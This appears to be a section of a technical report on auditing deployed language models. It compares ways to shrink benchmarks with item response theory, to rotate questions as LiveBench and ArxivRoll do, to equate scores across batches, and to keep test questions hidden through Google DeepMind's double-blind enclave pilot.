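Unequal weights can make the score less stable across repeated audits because they give a few answers more influence over it. In the example, if the model got the easy item wrong on the next run, the weighted average would fall by 50 points, compared with 33 if the three items counted equally.

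### The error at 100 items

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. With 100 anchors per test, the best versions were off by about two points on average on each benchmark. On MMLU, the error was below four points for every model except one with an extremely low score. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 30 anchors per test were enough, which cut the number of items from 29,000 to 180.

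They also worked out how many randomly chosen items would do as well, drawing evenly from each subject where a test had several:

| Benchmark | Full size | Anchors used | Random items needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (six tests) | about 29,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 100 | more than 400 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 100 | 200 |
| HELM Lite (ten tests) | about 10,000 | 1,000 | not reported |

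The MMLU figure is consistent with the standard error formula. The average size of a random error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so an average error of two points corresponds to a standard error of 2.5 points. For a model that gets 60% of items right, reaching that standard error takes 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.025², or about 380 items.

The method still worked when the test models were newer than the ones used to build it, by about three weeks in the main test and three months in another. It also worked fairly well on 40 models specialized for fields such as code, biology or finance. A simpler version, which clustered items directly by which past models had answered them correctly, did clearly worse on the specialized models.

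Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, and for models much more capable than earlier ones. They recommended periodically choosing new anchors and refitting the IRT model.

### Fluid Benchmarking chooses each item as it goes

tinyBenchmarks gives every model the same 100 items. A strong model will almost certainly get the easy ones right, so they add little to what the auditor knows. Many examinations for people avoid this problem by choosing each question according to the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the same idea to language models.

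Their IRT model has a single ability for each benchmark and writes the formula slightly differently:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The discrimination a plays the same role as α. The difficulty b is now on the same scale as ability, so a model has a 50% chance on an item when θ equals b. After each answer, the software re-estimates θ and picks the unused item with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would sharpen the estimate:

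information = a² × p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%. In the ten-item example, at θ = 1.1, an easy item has an information value of 0.04, a medium item 0.19 and a hard item 0.21. The software would select the other hard item next, because it provides about five times as much information as an easy one.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted their item parameters to 102 models, then tested the method on 61 to 94 training checkpoints from each of six other models. They compared it with two simpler approaches that used random items, one reporting plain accuracy and the other using IRT to estimate ability. They measured validity by rank distance, the gap between a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. They also measured variation, which is the sum of the score's movements, up or down, between consecutive checkpoints, divided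 by its net change over the whole of training. A score that rose smoothly would have a variation of about 1.

| Items per benchmark | Rank distance: random, accuracy | Random, IRT | Fluid | Variation: random, accuracy | Random, IRT | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

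On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking beat random sampling on both measures with one fiftieth as many items. Across all six benchmarks, it did slightly worse with 10 items than random sampling did with 500. IRT accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, and choosing items adaptively accounts for most of the improvement in stability.

tinyBenchmarks did badly on stability. With 100 items its rank distance was a respectable 9.8, but its variation was 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items. A method can therefore estimate the full score well and still produce a jumpier series of scores than a plain random sample, which is a serious weakness in a test meant to be run every week.

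Adaptive choice also lets the auditor stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, which took from about 20 to more than 80 items in one test. It avoids most questions with wrong answer keys too, because strong models often "fail" them, which lowers the questions' discrimination. A 100-item random sample of MMLU averaged 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 for a Fluid sample.

The result is an ability estimate, not a percentage of correct answers. It depends on good item parameters, which are hard to get for the most capable models. If none of the 102 models answered an item correctly, fitting the IRT model doesn't show whether the item is slightly or vastly too hard. A model better than all 102 soon reaches a group of items that all have the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore advise refitting the IRT model regularly.

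The evidence comes from models in training, whose abilities change a great deal, whereas a deployed model may not change at all between two audits. Its answers will still vary a little, so it may receive different items each time. The IRT model must then equate the scores, which means adjusting them so that results from different items are comparable, and any errors in its item parameters will affect the comparison. Using the same items in every audit avoids this problem.

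### What happens when the new model is better

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, questioned whether choosing items carefully is worthwhile. They compared 11 methods for estimating full scores on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In their main tests, each method estimated a new model's score from its answers to only 50 items.

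In one test, they split the models at random, so the models used for testing resembled those used for fitting. In the other, they fitted each method to the worse-performing half of the models and tested it on the top 30%. The second test is closer to what happens when a developer releases a new flagship model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 100 items | Better models, 50 items | Better models, 100 items |
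|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Random items with regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Weighted anchors, clustered by past answers | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| tinyBenchmarks blend | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

When the models were similar, the tinyBenchmarks blend had a smaller error than the average score on random items. So did a much simpler method, a regression fitted on past models that predicts the full score from the pattern of answers to 50 random items. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how answers relate to scores, and the choice of items mattered little.

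The regression predicted poorly when the new models were stronger than all those it had been fitted on, because the relationship it had learned did not extend to them. Its average error rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points, almost three times that of a plain average, and was still 11.1 points with 200 items. The tinyBenchmarks blend degraded less, losing its advantage and becoming slightly less accurate than a random average.

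This result is less favourable than that of the date-based test by Maia Polo and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately left a gap in ability. The date-based test doesn't guarantee such a gap, because a model released three weeks later is not necessarily better than every model before it.

One method, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), beat the random average in both tests. It uses past models only to correct for luck in the draw of items. Suppose a model gets 70% of 50 random items right, and a formula based on past models' answers predicts 66% on those items and 62% on the rest of the benchmark. The sample was apparently about four points too easy, so the estimate becomes about 66%. If the predictions are poor, the correction is close to zero on average and the method behaves much like a random sample. AIPW reduced the error for better models by only about 13% with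 50 items and by 2% with 200.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a random sample with twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar models. Their averages don't fully support this. For similar models, 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, which matched the tinyBenchmarks blend with 50 items but was larger than the error of regression with 50. For better models, 100 random items did beat every method that used 50, so an auditor who expects a new model to be unusually good should spend the money on more items.

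A later paper, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), supports the objection. It repeated the test with better models on seven datasets, using a tenth of the items. The random average beat the tinyBenchmarks blend and every other method except AIPW, and its results overlapped with AIPW's.

IRT also needs a thorough record of past answers. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested it with only a few answers per model on each task. With eight questions per task on 18 tasks from HELM, its average error was about 34 points, compared with 9 for a plain average of the same number of questions. On a second collection, the errors were 14 and 8 points. Such gaps in the record are common. In a large public store of evaluation results, 59% of pairs of models shared no benchmark. Helm and colleagues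 propose comparing the text of models' answers to similar questions, so that the models need not have answered the same ones. Combined with other estimates, this reduced the error to 7 points on HELM and 5 on the second collection.

### Rankings survive better than scores

Scores for AI agents are harder to estimate from a subset of tasks, because a benchmark may have only 50 tasks and the result depends on the harness as well as the model. Ndzomga's filter, which keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents passed, preserved rankings much better than scores. The range comes from the same p(1 − p) term that Fluid Benchmarking uses, where p is the pass rate. The term is 0.21 at 30% or 70%, close to its maximum of 0.25, but below 0.05 at 5%.

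The predicted scores were less reliable than the predicted rankings, especially when the new agents were more different from the earlier ones. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the correlation between the estimated and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every test. Ndzomga measured the accuracy of the predicted scores with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. R² was 0.90 when a single agent was new, but 0.65 when the agent's harness was also new. On Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing test, R² fell below zero with a new harness, while the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90.

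The filter needs full-benchmark results from five to ten agents and enough tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode, a scientific programming test, had only four such tasks out of 65. Ndzomga recommends using the reduced set to report only rankings, and rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in ability.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar result for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Adding tasks to each benchmark brought diminishing returns for the ranking. They estimated that about 14 tasks per benchmark would rank models adequately for $8,144, whereas the full set cost more than $47,000. But they warn that a reliable ranking does not imply reliable scores, because scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

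They also found that a ranking's reliability depends on what the auditor ranks. On a scale where 1 means no measurement error, rankings of particular combinations of model and harness had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models, which should hold for any harness, had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have added no more than 0.10. The higher figures are the relevant ones for auditing a finished product such as Claude Code, because its harness is part of what the customer buys.

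Random subsets often preserve rankings nearly as well as chosen ones. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a search for the 40 tasks that best reproduced the full scores. On systems not used in the search, the chosen tasks had a rank agreement of 0.90 and an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 0.88 and 3.7 points for random sets of 40. *Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) reports that random subsets ranked models better on average than Anchor Points, an earlier clustering method that tinyBenchmarks adapted. In one comparison, the average rank correlation was 0.955 for random subsets and 0.832 for Anchor Points.

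These averages don't show how poor an unlucky draw can be. In Ndzomga's tests on the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, random sets of about 20 tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.90, close to the filter's 0.92, but the worst set's correlation was only 0.70. An auditor draws a set once and then uses it for months, so it is worth checking a random set against any past results before adopting it.

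### BenchPress predicts benchmarks nobody has run

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others. It uses published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%).

Their method, BenchPress, first stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability. It then predicts each missing score as a sum:

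predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Each model has two u values and each benchmark has two v values, which the software fits to the known scores. Using more than two u-v pairs made the predictions worse. Across the whole table, one pattern mostly reflected general ability. Another separated kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

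When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Given results from only five inexpensive benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the mathematics test MATH-500, it predicted the others with a median error of 4.55 points. For 27 newly released models, it had a median error of 4.83 points when given only older models' scores and five scores for each new model. BenchPress also ranked 92.1% of model pairs correctly, if differences of up to five points count as ties.

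This accuracy may be enough to decide which benchmarks are worth running. But half of the predictions are off by more than the median error, and the table mixes scores from different harnesses, prompts and reasoning settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the harness alone can change a score by more than five points.

BenchPress is poorly suited to detecting a change in a deployed model. If an update damaged only the model's coding ability and an auditor reran five tests of knowledge and mathematics, BenchPress would still predict the old coding score. The method assumes that the usual relationships between benchmarks still hold, but a fault in one product may break them.

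### What this means for a repeated audit

All of these methods are judged by how well they reproduce the full benchmark's result, including any errors in its marking. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong et al., 2026) applied stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Of 18 neighbouring pairs of agents with different scores, 8 changed order, so a subset that matched the official ranking perfectly would also have had those 8 pairs wrong.

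IRT can help to find such faults before an auditor chooses the items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, added two parameters to the usual formula:

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling d is the chance that even a very able model gives the answer in the key. For each item, they checked whether a ceiling of 1 or 0 fitted the results better. A ceiling of 0 means the better a model is, the less often it agrees with the key, which suggests that the key is wrong. They applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks. A panel of strong models, whose verdicts were combined by GPT-5.4, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. Some of the errors came from older datasets, whose questions had been copied into later benchmarks without being checked.

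Wrong answer keys can also reveal contamination. Land and Bikel tested a model built to score other models' answers. It agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, while similar models agreed with 38%. The model may have been trained on the benchmark's data, although heavy tuning towards the benchmark could have had the same effect.

A small subset does not protect against leakage. If a model has memorized much of MMLU, 100 anchors will reproduce its inflated score. A published subset is also easier to contaminate than the full test. Maia Polo and colleagues put their 100-item versions online, and each MMLU anchor represents about 140 questions on average. Memorizing the answer to one anchor therefore adds about a percentage point to the weighted average, compared with less than a hundredth of a point for one question in the full test.

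Ranking models accurately is also much easier than measuring one model precisely. Suppose the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a 100-item test measures each with a standard error of four points. The correlation between true and measured scores is 15/√(15² + 4²), or 0.97, which would look excellent in any of the studies above, but it is that high only because the models are so far apart. If the auditor drew new items for each round, the minimum detectable effect for a single model would be about 16 points.

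Reusing the same items cancels the error from item choice, so how well a subset tracks changes in the model matters more to an auditor than the two-point error of tinyBenchmarks. A subset that is consistently five points too high could still track changes well if the model's answers were stable, while one that matches the full benchmark on average could be too noisy to track anything. To test a subset, the auditor has to run it several times on an unchanged model and then on one with a known fault.

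The best items for ranking may also be wrong for an audit. In the collaboration benchmark with the 40-task subset, at least 95% of the systems passed 28 of the tasks. These tasks hardly affect the ranking, and the benchmark's creators may replace them. But 26 of the 28 test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct, and an auditor would want to know if a deployed model started failing them.

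IRT predictions also assume that a model that fails easy items will fail most hard ones, as past models did. A serving fault may not follow that pattern. When Anthropic's servers occasionally inserted Thai characters into English answers, the fault could presumably have spoiled the answer to an easy question as readily as the answer to a hard one. IRT could misjudge the damage from such a fault because it uses past models' behaviour to predict results on unasked items. The auditor should therefore keep the raw answers to every item and compare them directly, whatever the summary score.

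Finally, these methods are hard to combine with private questions because they need past results, and an auditor who writes 1,000 new questions has none. Running them on 100 models would cost $4,000 at four cents an answer, and would send every question to many of the providers whose models the auditor wants to test. Open models running on the auditor's own computers would keep the questions private, but they are mostly weaker than the best commercial models, and Zhang and colleagues found that predictions fitted to weaker models were least reliable for stronger ones. A random sample of the new questions, fixed at the start and reused in each round, needs no past results.

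## LiveBench and ArxivRoll: replacing the questions on a schedule

Reusing the same questions makes audits easier to compare but gives the questions more chances to leak. Some benchmarks instead use dynamic items, newly written or generated for each round of testing. LiveBench replaces part of its question set at a time, and ArxivRoll builds a whole new set from recent research papers about every six months. But the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which changes the score even if the model is the same.

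### How LiveBench writes and marks its questions

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Many of the questions use recent material, such as mathematics competitions, news articles and public datasets. For one task, the developers correct the abstract of a new research paper by hand, then have a program insert common misspellings. The model must restore the original text exactly. In another task, the model must put the shuffled sentences of a recent film's synopsis back in order.

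Every LiveBench question has a fixed answer, so a program can mark the responses. White and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because such judges make many mistakes on hard questions. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 38–39% of answers to one mathematics competition and 42–46% of answers to logic puzzles.

Requiring fixed answers limits the questions the benchmark can include. A program can't easily grade a mathematical proof, so the developers remove some formulas from an existing proof and ask the model to put them back in the right places. This task is much easier than writing the proof.

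Programs also make marking errors, usually by failing to recognize a right answer in an unexpected format. According to LiveBench (2024), the project's GitHub page, the developers dropped a reasoning task in June 2024 because ambiguous answer parsing had produced misleading results. They regularly read samples of answers that the program marked wrong, and when they change a marking rule, they re-mark every model's answers. Auditors need to do the same, or the effect of a new marking rule could look like a change in the model.

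### How often LiveBench changes

LiveBench's policy is to replace a sixth of the questions each month, which refreshes the whole set about every six months. The developers replace the oldest and easiest tasks first, and they wait a month before publishing new questions.

Early updates were slower than that. LiveBench launched in June 2024, and White and colleagues report only two updates, although they tested a version of GPT-4o dated November 20. The first update added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132, or 13% of the set.

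The pace since then is harder to establish. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, an undated guide, lists April 25, 2025 as the latest release. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, restates the policy of monthly updates and counts 21 datasets in seven categories, up from the original 18 tasks in six. An auditor should rely on the release date attached to a score rather than the stated schedule.

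Epoch AI's *live bench* notes that each release has a fixed set of tasks and marking rules, so scores from the same release are comparable. But old releases stay in use after their questions become public. LLM Stats' *LiveBench 20241125* uses the November 2024 release to rank models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which came out in 2025. Those scores are no better protected against leakage than scores on an ordinary public benchmark.

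Even a new release contains some older material. White and colleagues acknowledge that some coding questions dated from November 2023 and that they had changed some competition questions only slightly, so all recent models had probably seen a small part of the benchmark.

### How ArxivRoll turns papers into one-time questions

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, go further by retiring every question after one round. They compare the method to a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each secret key only once. Their first set, 2024b, drew on preprints in eight fields, from computer science to economics, posted to arXiv between April and September 2024.

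A program selects short passages of about 100 words and avoids those full of formulas or tables. It then makes three kinds of multiple-choice question:

- **Sequencing:** The program cuts the passage into four parts and shuffles them. The model chooses the correct order from four options.
- **Cloze:** The program hides several sentences, and the model chooses which sentence belongs in each gap.
- **Prediction:** The program removes the last sentence and offers it alongside three similar sentences from the same paper.

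Two people review the questions and remove poor ones. After testing the models, Liang and colleagues publish the set and treat it as expired.

They also use the questions to estimate how much public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. For a public and a private test in the same subject, the "rugged score" is the gap between the two results divided by their average:

rugged score = 2 × (public − private) / (public + private)

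A model that gets 75% on the public test and 30% on the private one has a rugged score of 2 × 45/105, or 0.86. The full score averages this over all matched pairs of tests, then adds the same calculation for tests without a match. Several Phi and Qwen models scored above 1, which Liang and colleagues describe as overestimation of more than 100%. In some series, including Phi, newer models had both higher accuracy and higher rugged scores.

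These results are weak evidence of contamination because the public and private tests measure different skills. The public tests include MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, while the private ones test whether models can reconstruct passages. A model that had never seen an MMLU question could still score much higher on MMLU than on the private tests, which would give it a high rugged score.

Answer format is another problem. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, which a reasoning model may use up before it reaches its answer. Phi-4-Reasoning got less than 1% of the prediction questions right in every field, although random guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 3–6%, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 34–39%. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct probably failed to answer in the required form, and any failure on the private test raises the rugged score.

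The questions may also have been less fresh than they seem. Liang and colleagues used the 2024 set to test models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, whose training data could have included the papers. A model that has memorized a paper has an advantage in putting that paper's sentences back in order, even if the question itself was not in its training data.

There is better evidence that the generating program is consistent. Liang and colleagues used it to make 32 sets of questions from the same computer science papers, and Llama 3 8B's scores on them had a standard deviation of less than one point. The models' rankings also correlated at 0.61 to 0.76 with those on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. But the 32 sets came from the same papers, so questions from another half-year's papers could still be harder or easier.

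### Rewriting questions and filling in templates

Dynamic items can be handwritten versions of old questions as well as questions drawn from new documents. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) presents GSM1k, a handwritten counterpart to the GSM8K school mathematics problems. The accuracy gap of up to 13% that Al-Lawati and colleagues cite comes from comparing models on the two sets. White and colleagues saw the results as evidence that several models had overfitted to GSM8K.

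The models in that comparison are now old, but the design is still useful. Each model answers both sets of questions, so a change in the model cannot explain the gap between its two scores. The gap measures overfitting only if the two sets are equally hard, which the writers have to check separately.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) uses templates instead. A template replaces details of a problem, such as names and numbers, with blanks that a program can fill in many ways. Here is an invented template, with its generator and answer-checker in the programming language Python:

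```python
import random, re

TEMPLATE = ("{name} buys {b} boxes of {thing}, with {a} in each box, "
            "and gives away {c}. How many {thing} does {name} have left?")

def generate(seed):
    r = random.Random(seed)
    a, b = r.randint(6, 24), r.randint(3, 12)
    c = r.randint(1, a * b - 1)
    name = r.choice(["Amina", "Jonas", "Mei"])
    thing = r.choice(["pencils", "candles", "marbles"])
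    question = TEMPLATE.format(a=a, b=b, c=c, name=name, thing=thing)
    return question, a * b - c

def check(reply, answer):
    numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+", reply.replace(",", ""))
    return bool(numbers) and int(numbers[-1]) == answer
```

If the generator draws 12 candles per box, 4 boxes and 17 given away, the answer is 12 × 4 − 17 = 31. The limits on c ensure that Mei never gives away more candles than she has. The seed is a number that determines all the random choices, so the auditor can recreate any question later. The checker compares the last whole number in the reply with the answer, so it would mark "31.0" wrong because it reads the final 0 as a separate number. An auditor should test a checker on many real replies before relying on it.

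More complicated templates need more checking. LiveBench generates logic puzzles, such as working out which person in a line has which hobby, and uses a solver to confirm that each puzzle has exactly one solution. For its calculus problems, software checks whether the model's formula is mathematically equivalent to the expected one.

The candle template can produce 21,185 combinations of numbers and more than 190,000 different questions, but multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third solves all of them. A developer who has the template, or has logged enough questions to reconstruct it, can generate thousands of training examples. The model may then answer every new version correctly without getting better at other word problems. White and colleagues call this task contamination, to distinguish it from exposure to the test questions themselves. They object similarly to an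 earlier project that changed the numbers in a public mathematics benchmark, because the new questions remained very similar to what models had probably seen in training.

LiveBench keeps its question generators private and modifies them at each update to limit task contamination. It also makes the questions harder each time, which helps to separate the best models but makes scores from different releases harder to compare. If an auditor keeps the generator fixed, batches differ in difficulty only by chance, so scores are easier to compare, but model developers have a fixed pattern to train on.

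### Telling harder questions from a worse model

Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 76% after the auditor replaces the questions. The model may have got worse, or the new questions may be harder. To find out which, the auditor has to equate the two sets of scores.

The auditor can equate the old and new sets by keeping some old questions in the new one as shared items. If the model gets 80% of the kept questions and 75% of the new ones on the same day, the new ones are about five points harder for that model, and the auditor can add five points to later scores on them. If the old questions have leaked, the model will do too well on them, the new questions will look harder than they are, and the adjustment will inflate later scores.

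Errors also build up when the auditor equates scores repeatedly. If LiveBench followed its monthly schedule, releases a year apart would share no questions, and comparing them would require a chain of 12 adjustments. If each adjustment had an independent error of two points, the total error would be 2 × √12, or about 6.9 points.

The auditor can avoid that chain by running the same reference models on every batch. These are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the auditor can keep fixed copies. A change in their scores should then come from the questions or from chance. With these scores for every batch, the auditor can compare any two batches directly and use each question only once.

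In an invented example, the reference models fall from 70% to 64% on the new batch while the audited model falls from 80% to 76%. The new questions cost the references six points but the audited model only four:

adjusted change = (76 − 80) − (64 − 70) = +2 points

The audited model seems to have improved by two points even though its score fell. That interpretation depends on several assumptions.

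- **The references have not changed.** The auditor has to keep the same weights, numerical precision, serving software, sampling settings and marking rules. Changing the host or updating the harness could shift their scores.
- **Leakage has not affected the comparison.** If the references saw the old questions in training, their scores may have fallen because they had not seen the new ones. If the audited model trained on the new questions or their sources, its apparent improvement may be memorization.
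- **The new questions are harder by the same amount for every model.** This could fail if the new batch contains more long calculations and the references are unusually bad at those. It also depends on the scale.

The estimated improvement in this example depends on the choice of scale. The references' odds of a right answer fell about 24%, from 70:30 to 64:36. If the audited model's odds had fallen by the same proportion from 80:20, its score would have been 75.3%. On that scale, which matches a simple IRT model, the improvement is only 0.7 points.

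Random error is also a problem. Suppose each batch has 500 new questions, each model answers every question once, and the references behave like a single model. The audited model's four-point fall then has a standard error of 2.6 points. The adjusted change would have a standard error of 4.0 points if the errors in all four scores were independent. But all the models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard batch lowers all their scores and some of the error cancels. If the models' results on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.8 points.

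The minimum detectable effect is then 7.9 points, so a two-point improvement could easily be chance. To detect a two-point change reliably, the auditor would need about 7,700 new questions per batch. Using several reference models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it doesn't remove the random variation in the audited model's score that comes from which questions are in the batch.

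Among the models in every release, the average LiveBench score fell by about 1.2% between the original questions and the second update. White and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmark was getting harder. Rankings hardly changed, with correlations above 0.997 from one release to the next, but this isn't surprising because successive releases shared most of their questions.

ArxivRoll provides a better test because Liang and colleagues ran some of the same open-weight models on two entirely different batches of questions, 2025a and 2026a. The main score leaves out empty answers, so the table also shows how many questions each model answered in the later batch.

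| Model | Score on 2025a | Score on 2026a | Questions answered in 2026a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.6% | 30.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 27.5% | 27.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.7% | 22.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 (0324) | 40.5% | 37.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.4% | 33.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.2% | 38.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 (0528) | 0.0% | 43.2% | 33% |

The three smallest models' scores changed by less than half a point, but this is only weak evidence that the batches were about equally hard. All three scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so harder questions could not have lowered their scores much. Reference models are more informative if they score well above chance and well below 100%, preferably close to the audited model's score.

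One DeepSeek V3 model's score fell 2.9 points and the other's rose 5.5. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The new questions may have suited one model better, or the serving software may have changed between the tests. An auditor who had used only one of these models as a reference would have adjusted the other's score in the wrong direction.

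Qwen3-14B's apparent jump of 31 points came almost entirely from how the scoring handled empty answers. The 2025 score counted every answer, but the 2026 score left out empty ones, which made up 81% of the model's answers that year. Its share of correct answers across all questions rose only from 7.2% to 7.4%. The same rule put Kimi K2.6 at the top of the 2026 ranking with 70.8%, although it answered only 7.9% of the questions. Auditors should report the share of unanswered questions alongside the score, because a model that stops answering has become worse for its users.

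### The cost of new questions

Running LiveBench was fairly cheap in 2024. White and colleagues list costs from $0.90 for Claude 3 Haiku to about $54 for Claude 3 Opus. Their figure of about $48 for o1-preview is probably too low, because they appear to have assumed that it wrote as little as GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 395 tokens per answer, and reasoning models usually write far more.

The developers planned to test up to 50 models on 200 new questions a month. Even if every model had cost as much as Claude 3 Opus, this would have cost about $540 a month. They reduce the work of writing questions by using scripts to update nearly all the tasks, but they still have to revise the scripts, correct the abstracts for the misspelling task and write the spatial reasoning puzzles by hand.

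Writing every question by hand would cost much more. Suppose one specialist takes half an hour to write a question and another takes 15 minutes to check it, each at $40 an hour. A new 200-item suite would cost $6,000, while the weekly audit budgeted earlier costs $24 per endpoint to run. Replacing the suite every week would cost $312,000 a year. Replacing it every three months would cost $24,000 a year, almost five times the $4,992 it costs to run the suite weekly on four endpoints. Auditors could save money by sharing suites, since the writing cost doesn't depend on how many endpoints they test. However, a leak would then affect every auditor using the suite.

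Templates take more work to design than single questions, but additional versions take almost none. Checking still takes a lot of work, because a mistake in a generator or answer-checker can spoil every question that depends on it. Questions made from documents also need checking. A program can quickly shuffle a paper's sentences, but a person may have to decide whether more than one order makes sense.

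Calibration, which measures how hard the new questions are, costs little by comparison. If reference models cost a tenth as much to run as the audited model, testing five of them on the 200 items, three times each, would cost $12. When replacing a suite, the auditor could also run the old and new versions on the same day for an extra $24 per endpoint. With the invented pool of questions used earlier, this overlap would measure the difference in difficulty for the audited model with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Repeating it for four weeks would halve the error if the model stayed the same. The auditor could then keep the new suite for several months, which would spread the cost of writing it over many audits and allow precise comparisons between them.

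## Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot: keeping the questions hidden

An auditor can spend thousands of dollars on new questions and reveal them all to the provider on the first run. Auditors can avoid this with an open-weight model by testing it in private, but providers of proprietary models guard their weights too closely for that. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

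In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which a secured computer ran the model on the test questions, hiding the model from the evaluators and the questions from the developer. This addresses leaked questions, but a developer can still overfit to a hidden test by using its scores, and secrecy makes mistakes in the questions harder to find.

### How the pilot worked

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists Google DeepMind's four partners in the pilot. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks, supplied one set of prompts, and AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran its own set. OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

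The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the method in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

The secured computer is called an enclave. Its processor encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Someone who owns the machine, or even removes its memory chips, sees only scrambled data.

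The evaluator also needs to know what the enclave's software does with the prompts, which encryption alone does not show. The enclave therefore computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, a process called attestation. This is useful only if the evaluator knows which software the hash stands for, so the method relies on open-source code that outsiders can rebuild and compare.

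Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and any marking code.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If the two sides' code must fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to develop against.
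5. Each side uploads its code and its confidential material.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, provided that a program confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark, which no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses. The Singapore prompts were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can work on a commercial model but not how much the secrecy affected the results.

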